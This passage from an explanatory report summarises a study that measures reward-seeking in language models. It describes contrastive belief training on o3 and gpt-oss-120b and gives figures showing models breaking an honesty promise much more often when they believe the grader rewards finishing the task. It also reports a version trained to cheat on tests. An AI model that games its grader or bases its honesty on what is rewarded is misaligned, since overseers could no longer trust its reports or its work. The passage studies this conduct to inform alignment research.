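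More recent evidence concerns how models behave when they believe their grader and their developers want different things. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines *reward-seeking* as the extent to which a model bases its behaviour on what it believes a grader rewards. This is normally hard to observe, because a reward-seeking model behaves the same as one that aims to do the task whenever the grader rewards good work.

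To separate them, Højmark and colleagues trained two copies of the same model, each on a different set of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and company leaders who preferred honesty. The other set reversed the two preferences. Both copies were then given a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to be honest. The researchers ran this test on two versions of OpenAI's o3, saved early and late in a training run that had no safety training.

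| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The late version could be very honest, but only when it believed honesty would be rewarded. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions also tended to follow the grader's preferences more on neutral matters, such as which quotation marks to use. Their responses to preferences that didn't involve a grader changed much less, so the trend was not simply a growing tendency to follow any instruction in the documents.

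Beliefs about the grader shifted gpt-oss-120b's behaviour by an average of 33 percentage points in the unmodified model and 86 points in a version trained to cheat on tests.

None of these models were trained on a weaker reviewer's critiques, so the experiments don't measure how much such critiques would increase reward-seeking. They do suggest that training a model on more tasks with the same kind of grader may not remove reward-seeking. A model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward scores as well as one that tries to do the task, and higher when the grader is mistaken, so training doesn't penalise it.
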